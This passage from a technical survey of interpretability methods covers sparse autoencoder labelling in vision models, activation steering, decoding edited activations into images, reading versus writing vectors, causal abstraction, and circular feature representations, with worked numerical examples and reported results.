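People scored well above chance on every model. But they scored lower on each of the four models trained without labels than on ViT-B, the model of similar size trained on labelled images, even though the four are more capable general-purpose encoders. The written descriptions showed the same gap. People had the lowest click score on DINOv2 but were most confident about it, so people can feel they understand a latent when they don't.

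Models whose latents were active in small, well-defined areas tended to be easier to interpret (rank correlation of 0.91 with the click score, though across only six models). *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) similarly argues that top-activating images may fail to explain a feature that isn't tied to one place in the image.

Participants always saw the synthesised image together with the photographs and heat maps, so the experiment can't show whether feature visualisation helped. Repeating the experiment without the synthesised image would test this.

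### Asking a language model what a steered encoder "sees"

In a vision-language model, the image encoder passes its output to a language model, which can describe what a steered encoder represents. Ferrando and colleagues used these descriptions to label SAE latents without photographs.

1. Give the model a completely white image.
2. At one layer of the encoder, add the latent's decoder direction d at every position: h′ = h + αd.
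3. Ask the language model to describe the highlighted element in one sentence.

The researchers chose α by testing different values on 500 latents. They also tried a hybrid method, in which they gave the language model the latent's five top-activating images and added the direction to the encoder's activations for those images.

They scored the labels with the image-generator test described earlier, which gives an AUROC. The table shows results for a middle layer of Gemma 3's encoder. Its two columns differ in how the top-activating images were prepared, which does not affect the results for steering alone.

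| Basis of the label | Inactive patches blacked out | Heat map overlaid |
|---|---|---|
| Steering alone | 0.675 | 0.675 |
| Top-activating images | 0.723 | 0.791 |
| Both | 0.788 | 0.838 |

Steering alone produced worse labels than top-activating images, but combining the two produced better labels than either alone. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found the same pattern in their input test on language models. Like that test, the AUROC measures only what activates a latent, which puts steering at a disadvantage.

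The labels depend on the particular direction. In a control with 1,000 latents, steering alone reached 0.691, and random directions of the same length reached 0.439. But an individual label can still come from the language model instead of the direction. When the researchers gave Gemma 3 27B the white image without steering, it described a stylised bird in flight, while the two smaller versions correctly described a blank image. Gemma 3 27B still gave the best labels on average.

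### Background features labelled as animals

Ferrando and colleagues used a second score to see where steering labels and top-image labels disagree. A segmentation model marks the part of a photograph that fits the label, and the score is the overlap between this area and the area where the latent is active. They examined the 300 latents whose two labels differed most in score, and had Gemma 3 27B sort the labels into "background", "animal" and "other".

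The table counts the latents that steering labelled as background but the other methods labelled as an animal.

| Encoder and image format | Top-activating images | Top-activating images with steering |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, blacked out | 23 | 12 |
| Gemma 3, heat map | 125 | 116 |
| InternVL3, blacked out | 19 | 13 |
| InternVL3, heat map | 125 | 117 |

The cause is probably the same as in the earlier example of the bird on a branch, where the photographs showed the animal and the background together. A heat map leaves the animal visible, and the language model tends to describe the most prominent object. Blacking out the inactive patches hides most of the animal, which would explain why this format produced far fewer of these errors.

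Steering corrected only a few of the labels based on heat maps, because the animals were still in the images. Yet heat maps had the higher AUROC overall, so a format can give better labels on average but much worse ones for one kind of feature. The latents were chosen because their labels differed in quality, so the counts don't show how common the error is in the whole dictionary.

Labels from top-activating images scored higher when they were close in meaning to the steering label, so a researcher can use disagreement between the two to decide which labels to check by hand.

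### RecSAEI: decoding an edited activation into a picture

A one-sentence label can be too coarse to distinguish similar latents. In photographs of birds, one latent may respond to the presence of a pattern and another to its density, and both are active on the same feathers. *From Activation to Intervention* (Gu, Beattie and colleagues, 2026) shows such differences as pictures. Its method, RecSAEI, edits one latent and then uses a decoder to turn the edited activations back into an image.

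The edit scales the latent's own value. At patch p, where the activation is h_p and the latent's value is z_p, it gives

h_p′ = h_p + (γ − 1) × z_p × d

where d is the latent's decoder direction and γ is the scaling factor. If z_p is 3, then γ = 2 adds 3d, γ = 0 subtracts 3d, and γ = 1 changes nothing. The formula is equivalent to clamping the latent to γ times its original value.

RecSAEI edits only the patches where the latent is most active, choosing enough of them to cover at least 80% of the latent's total activation in the image. The edited activations pass through the last layer of the vision encoder. A separate decoder, trained to reconstruct images from the encoder's patch activations, then produces a picture. The researcher compares two of these pictures, one made with the latent reduced and the other with it increased.

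For one bird latent, the top-activating photographs showed pale tail feathers, but the latent could also have been responding to the tail's pose or to birds in flight. Increasing the latent made the tail whiter, which suggested that it was responding to colour.

To test whether such pictures help in general, Gu and colleagues gave GPT-5.6-Terra an explanation of a latent and two new photographs, and asked which photograph activated the latent more. They chose pairs of photographs that the vision encoder represented similarly but that differed strongly in the latent's activation. For each combination of dataset and encoder, they tested 1,000 latents with five pairs each. Random guessing would be right half the time. The table shows the results for the encoder DINOv3 on NABirds, a collection of bird photographs, and on ImageNet.

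| Explanation | NABirds | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Text label | 62.8% | 74.1% |
| High-activating examples | 66.3% | 74.7% |
| High-activating examples and edited pictures | 68.2% | 71.4% |
| High- and low-activating examples | 73.0% | 76.9% |
| High- and low-activating examples and edited pictures | 74.8% | 76.2% |

When the model already had high- and low-activating examples, adding the edited pictures raised accuracy by 0.4 to 1.8 percentage points in seven of the eight combinations of dataset and encoder. The exception was ImageNet with DINOv3, where accuracy fell from 76.9% to 76.2%. Gu and colleagues point out that ImageNet's broader categories make the task easier, which could explain a small gain but not a loss.

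Low-activating examples helped much more than edited pictures. On NABirds, adding them to high-activating examples raised accuracy by 6.7 points, and they require neither steering nor a decoder. The test also had no group with pictures edited along random directions, so it is unclear whether the small gain from edited pictures depends on using the latent's own direction.

### Editing latents of the whole image

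An SAE trained on the class token has latents that describe the whole image and are closer to the classifier's decision. RecSAEI's decoder accepts only patch activations, so Gu and colleagues change a class-token latent by changing the patch latents that influence it.

For each patch, the method computes g, the gradient of the class-token latent with respect to the patch's activation, and keeps the patches with the largest gradients. The dot product g · d estimates how strongly a patch latent with direction d affects the class-token latent. Each patch latent's score is the sum of |z × (g · d)| over the selected patches, where z is the latent's value at each patch. A patch latent scores highly only if it is both active in the image and influential. The method then steers along the sum of the highest-scoring patch latents' directions, each weighted by g · d.

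When the researchers dropped the activity requirement and selected 128 patch latents by influence alone, 96% of them were inactive in all the selected patches, and the edits became less stable at higher strengths. Steering directly along the gradient was even worse and soon ruined the picture.

The same patch latent scored highest in all three class-token latents that the researchers broke down in detail. Unexpectedly, it was more active on the background than on the bird. The researchers interpret it as a signal that helps the encoder separate an object from its surroundings.

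### How much the decoder determines the picture

A decoded picture reflects both the edited activation and what the decoder learned in training. The decoder learned from activations of real photographs, and an edit can produce activations unlike any of them. The decoder may then leave out part of the edit or add details that usually accompany the edited property. For example, if most birds with white tails in its training data had yellow beaks, increasing a latent for white tails could also turn the beak yellow. Comparing the result with an unedited reconstruction removes errors the decoder always makes, but not errors caused by the edit.

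Gu and colleagues checked this by feeding the decoded pictures back into the vision encoder and measuring the latent again. The latent had moved in the intended direction in 64.4% of cases for patch latents and 87.0% for class-token latents. Random changes would move it in the intended direction about half the time, so a picture is weak evidence about an individual patch latent unless it has passed this check.

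A large change inside the encoder can disappear or even reverse in the decoded image. In one comparison on class-token latents, steering along the gradient raised the target latent by 342.5 on average, but after decoding and re-encoding, the latent was 18.5 lower than in the unedited reconstruction. With RecSAEI's sparse directions, the average increase was 99.8 inside the encoder and 33.9, about a third as much, after decoding and re-encoding.

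Feature visualisation doesn't have this problem, because the search measures the target's activation on the image itself at every step. Its results can look unnatural, but they activate the target. A decoder tends to produce a natural-looking picture whether or not it changes the latent as intended. The language model in Ferrando and colleagues' method has a role similar to the decoder's, and it makes the same kind of error when it describes a bird in a blank image.

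Re-encoding can show that a picture affects the latent, but not which part of the picture is responsible. In the example with the white tail and yellow beak, the tail would raise the latent's activation, but the researcher could mistakenly attribute the increase to the beak. A second decoder trained on different images would help, since details that appear with only one decoder are unlikely to come from the vision encoder.

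### Visual Sparse Steering

Another way to test SAE latents is to see whether strengthening them makes a classifier more accurate. Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues did this in *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) with a method called Visual Sparse Steering. They used CLIP, which can classify an image without further training by comparing the image's vector with a text vector for each class name and choosing the closest.

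The method encodes the image vector x with a TopK SAE, multiplies every active latent by the same factor γ, and adds the resulting change to x with strength λ:

x′ = x + λ(γ − 1) × (z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …)

Here each z is the value of an active latent, and each d is that latent's decoder direction. The method then rescales x′ to the length of x. The SAE learns from unlabelled images of the target dataset, so the procedure needs no labels.

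The table shows accuracy for ViT-B/32, the version of CLIP with larger patches. CUB-200 contains images of bird species, while CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet contain small images of many kinds of object.

| Image vector | CIFAR-100 | CUB-200 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.1% | 51.8% | 56.6% |
| Replaced by the SAE's copy | 58.2% | 48.1% | 36.3% |
| Visual Sparse Steering | 64.5% | 52.7% | 58.1% |

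Steering raised accuracy by 0.93 to 4.12 percentage points across these datasets and two versions of CLIP. Replacing the vector with the SAE's copy lowered accuracy in every case. Olson and colleagues found that SAE codes often preserve what a classifier needs, but they trained a new classifier on the codes, whereas CLIP's text vectors are fixed and can't adapt to errors in the copy.

The gains are real but say little about individual latents. The sum in the formula is the SAE's copy of x minus the decoder's constant vector b, which is close to the average activation. If the copy were perfect, the formula would become

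x′ = x + α(x − b), with α = λ(γ − 1)

For example, if b = (1, 1), x = (3, 2) and α = 0.5, the result is (4, 2.5). The image vector moves further from the average, which exaggerates what is distinctive about the image. The latents and their directions no longer appear in the formula, so the calculation doesn't require an SAE.

Chatzoudis and colleagues derive this result and use it to explain why the method works. With a real SAE, the method differs from the simple calculation only by α times the SAE's reconstruction error. Their main comparison leaves out the simple calculation, so it can't show that the SAE contributes anything.

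A variant that treats latents differently is a better test. For each image, the researchers retrieved the 50 most similar training images and split them into those that seemed to belong to the same class and the rest. They averaged the SAE codes in each group and steered along the difference between the two averages. For comparison, they did the same with CLIP's original vectors, which is the ordinary difference-in-means method.

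With the retrieved images grouped by their true labels, the SAE version raised accuracy by up to 21.4 points. But the difference in means did nearly as well or better in most cases, so most of the improvement came from the labelled neighbours. With ViT-B/16, the CLIP model with smaller patches, the SAE version reached 85.4% on CIFAR-100 and 81.6% on Tiny-ImageNet, while the difference in means reached 84.1% on both.

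The SAE was more useful when the neighbours' labels came from CLIP's own predictions. On CUB-200 with ViT-B/32, accuracy was 51.8% without steering, 52.8% with the SAE version and 47.9% with the difference in means. Restricting the steering vector to the SAE's directions may have filtered out some of the noise from wrong predictions.

All these gains depend on an SAE that fits the images. When the researchers trained a single SAE on three datasets, its squared error on CUB-200 was almost twice the error from always returning the average activation. Steering with it lowered accuracy on CUB-200 by 2.95 points for one version of CLIP and 5.84 for the other. On photographs of aircraft, which were not in its training data, accuracy with ViT-B/32 fell from 24.9% to 18.6%. The researchers then added a rule to skip steering on any image where the SAE's error was too high. Accuracy on the aircraft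 returned to 24.9% because the rule skipped nearly all of those images.

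## Whether one theory covers all three methods

If a feature is a direction in activation space, all three methods apply to the same object. Feature visualisation finds inputs that produce strong activation along that direction, steering moves activations along it, and training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) yields a set of candidate directions that may include it. Researchers can then use a direction from one method in another. For example, they steer with the decoder direction of an SAE latent, or generate an image that activates the latent.

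This argument assumes that the vector that detects a feature is also the vector that produces it. In general, these are two different vectors.

### Reading vectors and writing vectors

Neuroscientists who trained classifiers on brain recordings often took a large weight on one measurement channel as a sign that the brain area behind it was involved in the task. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) showed that this inference can be wrong. It distinguishes a filter, the weights that extract a signal from the channels, from a pattern, which describes how strongly the signal appears in each channel. In a neural network, a filter is a vector for reading a feature and a pattern is a vector for writing it.

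One of their examples has two channels and two experimental conditions. The average measurement is (1.5, 0) in one condition and (−1.5, 0) in the other, so only channel 1 contains the signal. Both channels contain noise, and when the noise raises channel 1 it tends to lower channel 2. The best linear classifier computes x₁ + 2x₂, so its filter is (1, 2). It gives twice as much weight to channel 2, which has no signal, because adding that channel cancels some of the noise in channel 1. The correlation with the condition is 0.83 for channel 1 alone, 0.04 for channel 2 alone and 0.92 for the combination.

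Haufe and colleagues prove that the following formula converts a filter w into its pattern a:

a = Σw / (variance of w · x)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the measurements. In the example, the channels have variances of 3.27 and 0.15 and a covariance of −0.30, if both conditions are equally common. Multiplying Σ by the filter gives

(3.27 × 1 − 0.30 × 2, −0.30 × 1 + 0.15 × 2) = (2.67, 0)

The variance of x₁ + 2x₂ is also 2.67, so the pattern is (1, 0), which correctly places the signal in channel 1. The filter and the pattern point the same way only in special cases, such as when the channels are uncorrelated and have equal variance.

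The difference in means is a pattern, here (3, 0), while a linear probe is a filter. This fits AxBench's finding that the two detect concepts equally well but the difference in means steers better. An SAE learns filters in its encoder and patterns in its decoder.

Feature visualisation maximises a reading, so it is naturally applied to a filter, but the result can be misleading. Among activations of length 1, x₁ + 2x₂ is highest at about (0.45, 0.89), which is mostly channel 2. An image built to maximise this reading could therefore mainly show what drives channel 2, which does not carry the signal.

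Like top-activating examples, a pattern is only correlational evidence. It includes whatever occurs with the feature in the data, and it doesn't show how later layers will respond when a researcher adds it to the activations.

### The causal inner product

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, instead define writing vectors by their effect on the output. They study the last step of a language model. By then the model has turned the text so far into a context vector λ, and it has a fixed vector γ for every word in its vocabulary. The probability that a word comes next is proportional to exp(λ · γ).

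"The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models" defines a concept as something that can change while everything else stays the same, such as the change from male to female between "king" and "queen". The difference between the output vectors for these two words is a reading vector, because its dot product with λ, the model's vector for the context, gives the log odds of "queen" against "king". If the differences for all such pairs point the same way, a single direction can be used to read the concept for all of them.

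The writing vector for male to female has to raise the odds of "queen" against "king" without affecting concepts that can vary independently, such as capitalisation. Its dot product with the male-to-female reading vector must therefore be positive, and its dot product with the reading vectors for those other concepts must be zero. Suppose four words have the vectors in the table. The reading vector is then (1, 0) for male to female and (1, 1) for lower case to upper case.

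| Word | Vector | Change in score after adding (1, 0) to the context | Change in score after adding (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| king | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| queen | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| King | (1, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| Queen | (2, 1) | 2 | 1 |

Adding the reading vector (1, 0) makes "queen" more likely but also raises the odds of a capital letter. The writing vector (1, −1) raises both feminine words equally and leaves the odds of a capital letter unchanged.

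Park and colleagues link the two vectors through what they call a causal inner product. This replaces the ordinary dot product with one under which independently variable concepts are at right angles. They prove that it turns each concept's reading vector into its writing vector, and they estimate it as follows:

writing vector = (covariance matrix of the word vectors)⁻¹ × reading vector

For the four words above, the formula gives (4, −4), which has the same direction as (1, −1).

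The ordinary dot product cannot play this role because training does not fix the angles between word vectors. An engineer could stretch the space of word vectors and compensate in the context vectors without changing any prediction. Readings such as λ · γ would also stay the same, but the angle between two concepts' reading vectors would change. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes more generally that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations count as the same. If a stretched version counts as the same representation, whether two features are at right angles is not a fact about the network.

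Park and colleagues tested the theory on LLaMA-2 with 7 billion parameters. For 26 of 27 concepts, the differences between word pairs aligned with a common direction much more closely than differences between random pairs did. The exception was the relation between a thing and its parts. The French-to-Spanish reading vector, computed from single words, also separated passages of French and Spanish Wikipedia. When the researchers added the male-to-female writing vector after "Long live the", "queen" became the most likely next word and "king" dropped out of the top five.

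The proofs require strong assumptions. Each concept must have exactly two values, and the output word alone must determine which one applies. There must be enough concepts that can vary independently to span the whole space. The values of any two such concepts must also be uncorrelated across words drawn at random from the vocabulary. Even then, many inner products meet the conditions, and Park and colleagues had no principle for choosing among them. Their results cover only the final layer, whereas researchers mostly steer and train SAEs in earlier layers.

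Superposition creates a further difficulty, because the theory can then hold only approximately. If a model stores more independently variable concepts than the space has dimensions, they cannot all be at right angles under any inner product, so no causal inner product exists. In the earlier example of a layer with two units and three concepts, a writing vector for concept 2 would need a dot product of zero with both f1 and f3, and only (0, 0) meets that condition.

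In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (2025), Park and colleagues extended the theory to concepts without a natural opposite, such as "is an animal". They represented each category as a polytope, a shape with flat sides, and tested this on more than 900 concepts. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* objects that the right angles and polytopes appear almost everywhere, including where they should not. If so, finding them is weak evidence for the theory, and the steering results are a better test.

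### Comparing methods by intervention

*Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) describes several methods as the same three operations: encode an activation into features, edit one feature, and decode the result into a new activation. The methods differ in which features they use. An SAE uses its latents, and the logit lens uses the tokens in the vocabulary. The tuned lens also uses tokens, but applies a learned linear transformation first. A probe has only one feature. The paper includes steering vectors and prompting as baselines, but leaves out feature visualisation.

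The lenses have no decoder, so Bhalla and colleagues build one by approximately inverting the encoder, which is another way to turn reading vectors into writing vectors. In the four-word example, inverting the reading vectors (1, 0) and (1, 1) gives the writing vectors (1, −1) and (0, 1). Adding either one changes one reading and leaves the other unchanged. A feature's writing vector therefore depends on which other features the researcher wants to keep fixed.

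They then steered four language models towards ten simple topics, such as coffee, chess and San Francisco, using 210 open-ended prompts. An intervention counted as successful if the topic's word or phrase appeared in the generated text, and a language model rated the text's coherence. The two lenses generally succeeded most often, with success rates of about 50% and 60% when coherence stayed within one point of its normal value. The probes had classified every test sentence correctly, but needed much larger changes to the activation to steer the model. Prompting gave a better balance of success and coherence than any of these methods.

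The task suits the lenses, because their features are tokens and success means producing a particular word. The researchers could not use the logit lens for the harder target of writing in French. SAEs were also at a disadvantage, because the model received the edited copy without the reconstruction error added back.

More direct evidence on whether the methods find the same thing comes from Bhalla and colleagues, who compared the directions in which the methods changed the activation for each topic. If every method were editing the same feature, these directions should be similar. The SAE's changes somewhat resembled those of steering vectors and probes, but were nearly at right angles to those of the lenses, even when all the methods worked. The SAE's reconstruction error may account for some of the difference. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that the lenses capture the next token, while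 the other methods tend to capture the text so far. If so, a model may have one direction for having read about coffee and another for being about to mention it.

### Causal abstraction

In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) ask whether a simple causal model correctly predicts the results of interventions on a network. Suppose a researcher thinks that a network which adds three numbers, a, b and c, begins by adding the first two. The simple model computes S = a + b and then outputs S + c. To test it, the researcher runs the network on 1 + 2 + 3 and on 4 + 5 + 6, then repeats the first run with the features that supposedly represent S set to their values from the second. The simple model predicts an output of 9 + 3 = 12. Geiger and colleagues call this swap an interchange intervention. They measure how faithful the simple model is by the share of such tests in which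 the network's output matches the model's prediction.

In this framework, an SAE translates activations into new variables. The translation would be exact if the SAE had no reconstruction error, but real SAEs have some, so it is approximate. A researcher still has to match the latents to variables in the simple model, and use the interchange interventions to test whether the match is right.

The framework also covers steering. A researcher who can predict the effects of interchange interventions can also control the network, but the reverse does not hold. Suppose that one unit is 0 for every real input, although later layers would respond if it changed. Steering the unit to 5 alters the output. An interchange intervention only replaces 0 with 0, so it has no effect, which correctly shows that the unit plays no part in the network's normal computation. Geiger and colleagues can still describe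 steering as causal abstraction by matching steering operations to changes in the simple model, but the result then explains how to control the network, not how it reasons.

The paper covers many methods, but not feature visualisation. A synthesised image could be the input for the second run in an interchange intervention, but so could any photograph, and the test would not use the fact that the image maximises a feature. The paper gives definitions and proofs and does not compare methods on real networks. It offers a common language for stating the claims made with each method, but does not predict that the methods will agree.

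### Features that need more than one direction

The case for unity also depends on each feature having a single direction. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) used SAEs to look for features that cannot be split into independent one-dimensional parts. They found circular arrangements of the days of the week and the months of the year in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, and showed that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use such circles to add numbers of days or months.

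A circular representation causes problems for all three methods. If the seven days of the week are spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1, with Monday at (1, 0), then Tuesday and Sunday have the same dot product with Monday's direction, 0.62, so that dot product cannot distinguish them. A visualisation that maximises it would show Monday and reveal nothing about the circle.

No constant steering vector can shift every day of the week forward by three days. Moving from Monday to Thursday requires adding (−1.90, 0.43), while moving from Friday to Monday requires adding (1.90, 0.43). A rotation by 154 degrees works for every day. An SAE can represent the days with seven separate latents, but its dictionary then doesn't show that the days form a circle.

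For this reason, researchers have begun to steer along curves. In 2026, Daniel Wurgaft and colleagues fitted a smooth curve through the seven days and moved activations along it, and the model's predictions changed smoothly from one day to the next. This suggests that the points between two days have a meaning, such as a time of day. Engels and colleagues had also found that the circle represents time as continuous.

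Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this idea, mainly on Llama 3.1 8B. When they moved the activation around the ring at layer 2, the output hardly changed near each day and changed quickly between days. Steering changed the output smoothly only at layer 28, near the end of the network. On prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", moving the activation halfway towards a neighbouring day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large move along a time-related direction outside the ring changed it by one to two hours.

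Uncertainty about the day did not fill the gaps between days on the ring either. When a prompt treated two days as equally likely, the activation moved 21% to 27% closer to the centre of the ring but usually stayed near the direction of one of the two days. In text from the web, the wording before the day shifted all seven positions together. After the researchers subtracted this shift, the activations formed seven separate clusters.

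These results are consistent with a circular arrangement of the days, but they undermine the idea that every point on the circle means something. They also make the days look more like ordinary superposition, with seven overlapping directions in a plane and distance from the centre reflecting confidence. Gupta and colleagues note that days are discrete, so a continuous concept such as colour might behave differently. Part of the step-like pattern comes from the model's scores for the day names.

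*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) extends SAE theory to such shapes and describes two ways of capturing them. In the first, dictionary entries are directions, and a small group of them can span the space that contains the whole shape. In the second, entries are points along the shape, and every reconstruction is a weighted average of a few of them. The days of the week could be captured by directions that span the plane or by seven points on the ring. Either way, a group of entries represents the feature, so visualising or steering with one entry at a time covers only part of it.

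Causal abstraction accommodates such features more easily than the theory of Park and colleagues does, because a variable in the simple model can correspond to a space of several dimensions.

### What each SAE design assumes

Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) show in *Projecting Assumptions* that the design of an SAE's encoder already contains assumptions about how concepts are arranged. So although an SAE learns from activations alone, the features it finds still depend on those assumptions.

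A latent in a ReLU or JumpReLU SAE is active on one side of a flat boundary. It can represent a concept cleanly only if such a boundary separates that concept from all the others. If three concepts lie along the same direction at strengths 1, 2 and 3, no single latent can be active for the middle one alone, because any flat boundary leaves at least one of its neighbours on the same side.

A TopK SAE chooses its active latents by rank. If the biases are zero, doubling an activation doubles every encoder value and leaves the ranking unchanged, so the SAE separates concepts by angle, regardless of length. Fixing the number of active latents also amounts to assuming all concepts have the same number of dimensions, although a yes-or-no property and the days of the week have different numbers. The artificial data on which TopK recovered nearly every feature suited this design, because every activation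 contained about 20 one-dimensional features.

Hindupur and colleagues tested SAEs on artificial data and on activations from real models, and found that the SAEs missed concepts that didn't fit the assumptions built into their designs. A new design, SpaDE, found some of the missed concepts because it allows for curved boundaries and concepts of different dimensions. The researchers conclude that no single SAE design will be best for every model. An SAE's dictionary is therefore a list of candidate features based on one hypothesis about what features are like, and a different design can produce a different list.

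SAE designs also differ on whether a feature can be negative. Standard SAEs allow only positive values, so "male" and "female" need separate latents. *AbsTopK* (2025) proposes keeping the k values furthest from zero. With encoder values of 3.0, 0.6, 0.2 and −1.0 and k = 2, it keeps 3.0 and −1.0 instead of 3.0 and 0.6. One latent can then represent a pair of opposites, as a steering vector does when a researcher reverses its sign. In tests on four language models, AbsTopK did better than TopK and JumpReLU at probing and steering, and matched or exceeded the difference in means.

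*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) only partly confirmed the advantage. AbsTopK reduced reconstruction error by 30% to 40% on artificial data, but had a higher error than TopK on activations from both real models tested, perhaps because of differences in training.

Negative values also make features harder to identify. In the layer with two units and three concepts, if negative values were allowed, the code (0, 1, −2) would have a lower L1 penalty than the correct code (2, 3, 0). Counting active latents instead doesn't help, because both codes have two.

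### A shared workflow without a shared theory

The table compares the three proposals for a common account.

| Proposal | Feature visualisation | Activation steering | SAEs | Kind of result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | not covered | covered in the final layer | not covered | proofs, with tests on LLaMA-2 |
| Bhalla and colleagues | not covered | included as a baseline | covered | measurements on four models |
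| Geiger and colleagues | not covered | covered as a form of control | covered as approximate translations | definitions and proofs |

None of these theories includes feature visualisation, which is hard to add because the three methods depend on different things. A visualisation depends on the layers before the chosen activation, which determine what activations inputs can produce. Steering depends on the layers after it, which determine how the output responds. An SAE depends on how activations are distributed at the layer itself. The claim that features are directions does not specify how these three things are related. Training gives some reason to expect a connection, because later layers can only learn to use what earlier layers supply, but none of the theories predicts how close the connection will be.

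Researchers do share a workflow, in which they label an SAE latent and then test it by steering. This works without a common theory because each step can check the one before, but it requires the right vector at each step, which is the encoder for visualisation and the decoder direction for steering. Suppose the text synthesised for a latent repeatedly mentions coffee, but steering with the latent doesn't make the model mention coffee. At least one of these results would have to be wrong if all three methods applied to the same object, but both can be correct because the reading and writing vectors are separate. The model may use the latent to recognise coffee in a text and rely on a different direction to write about it.
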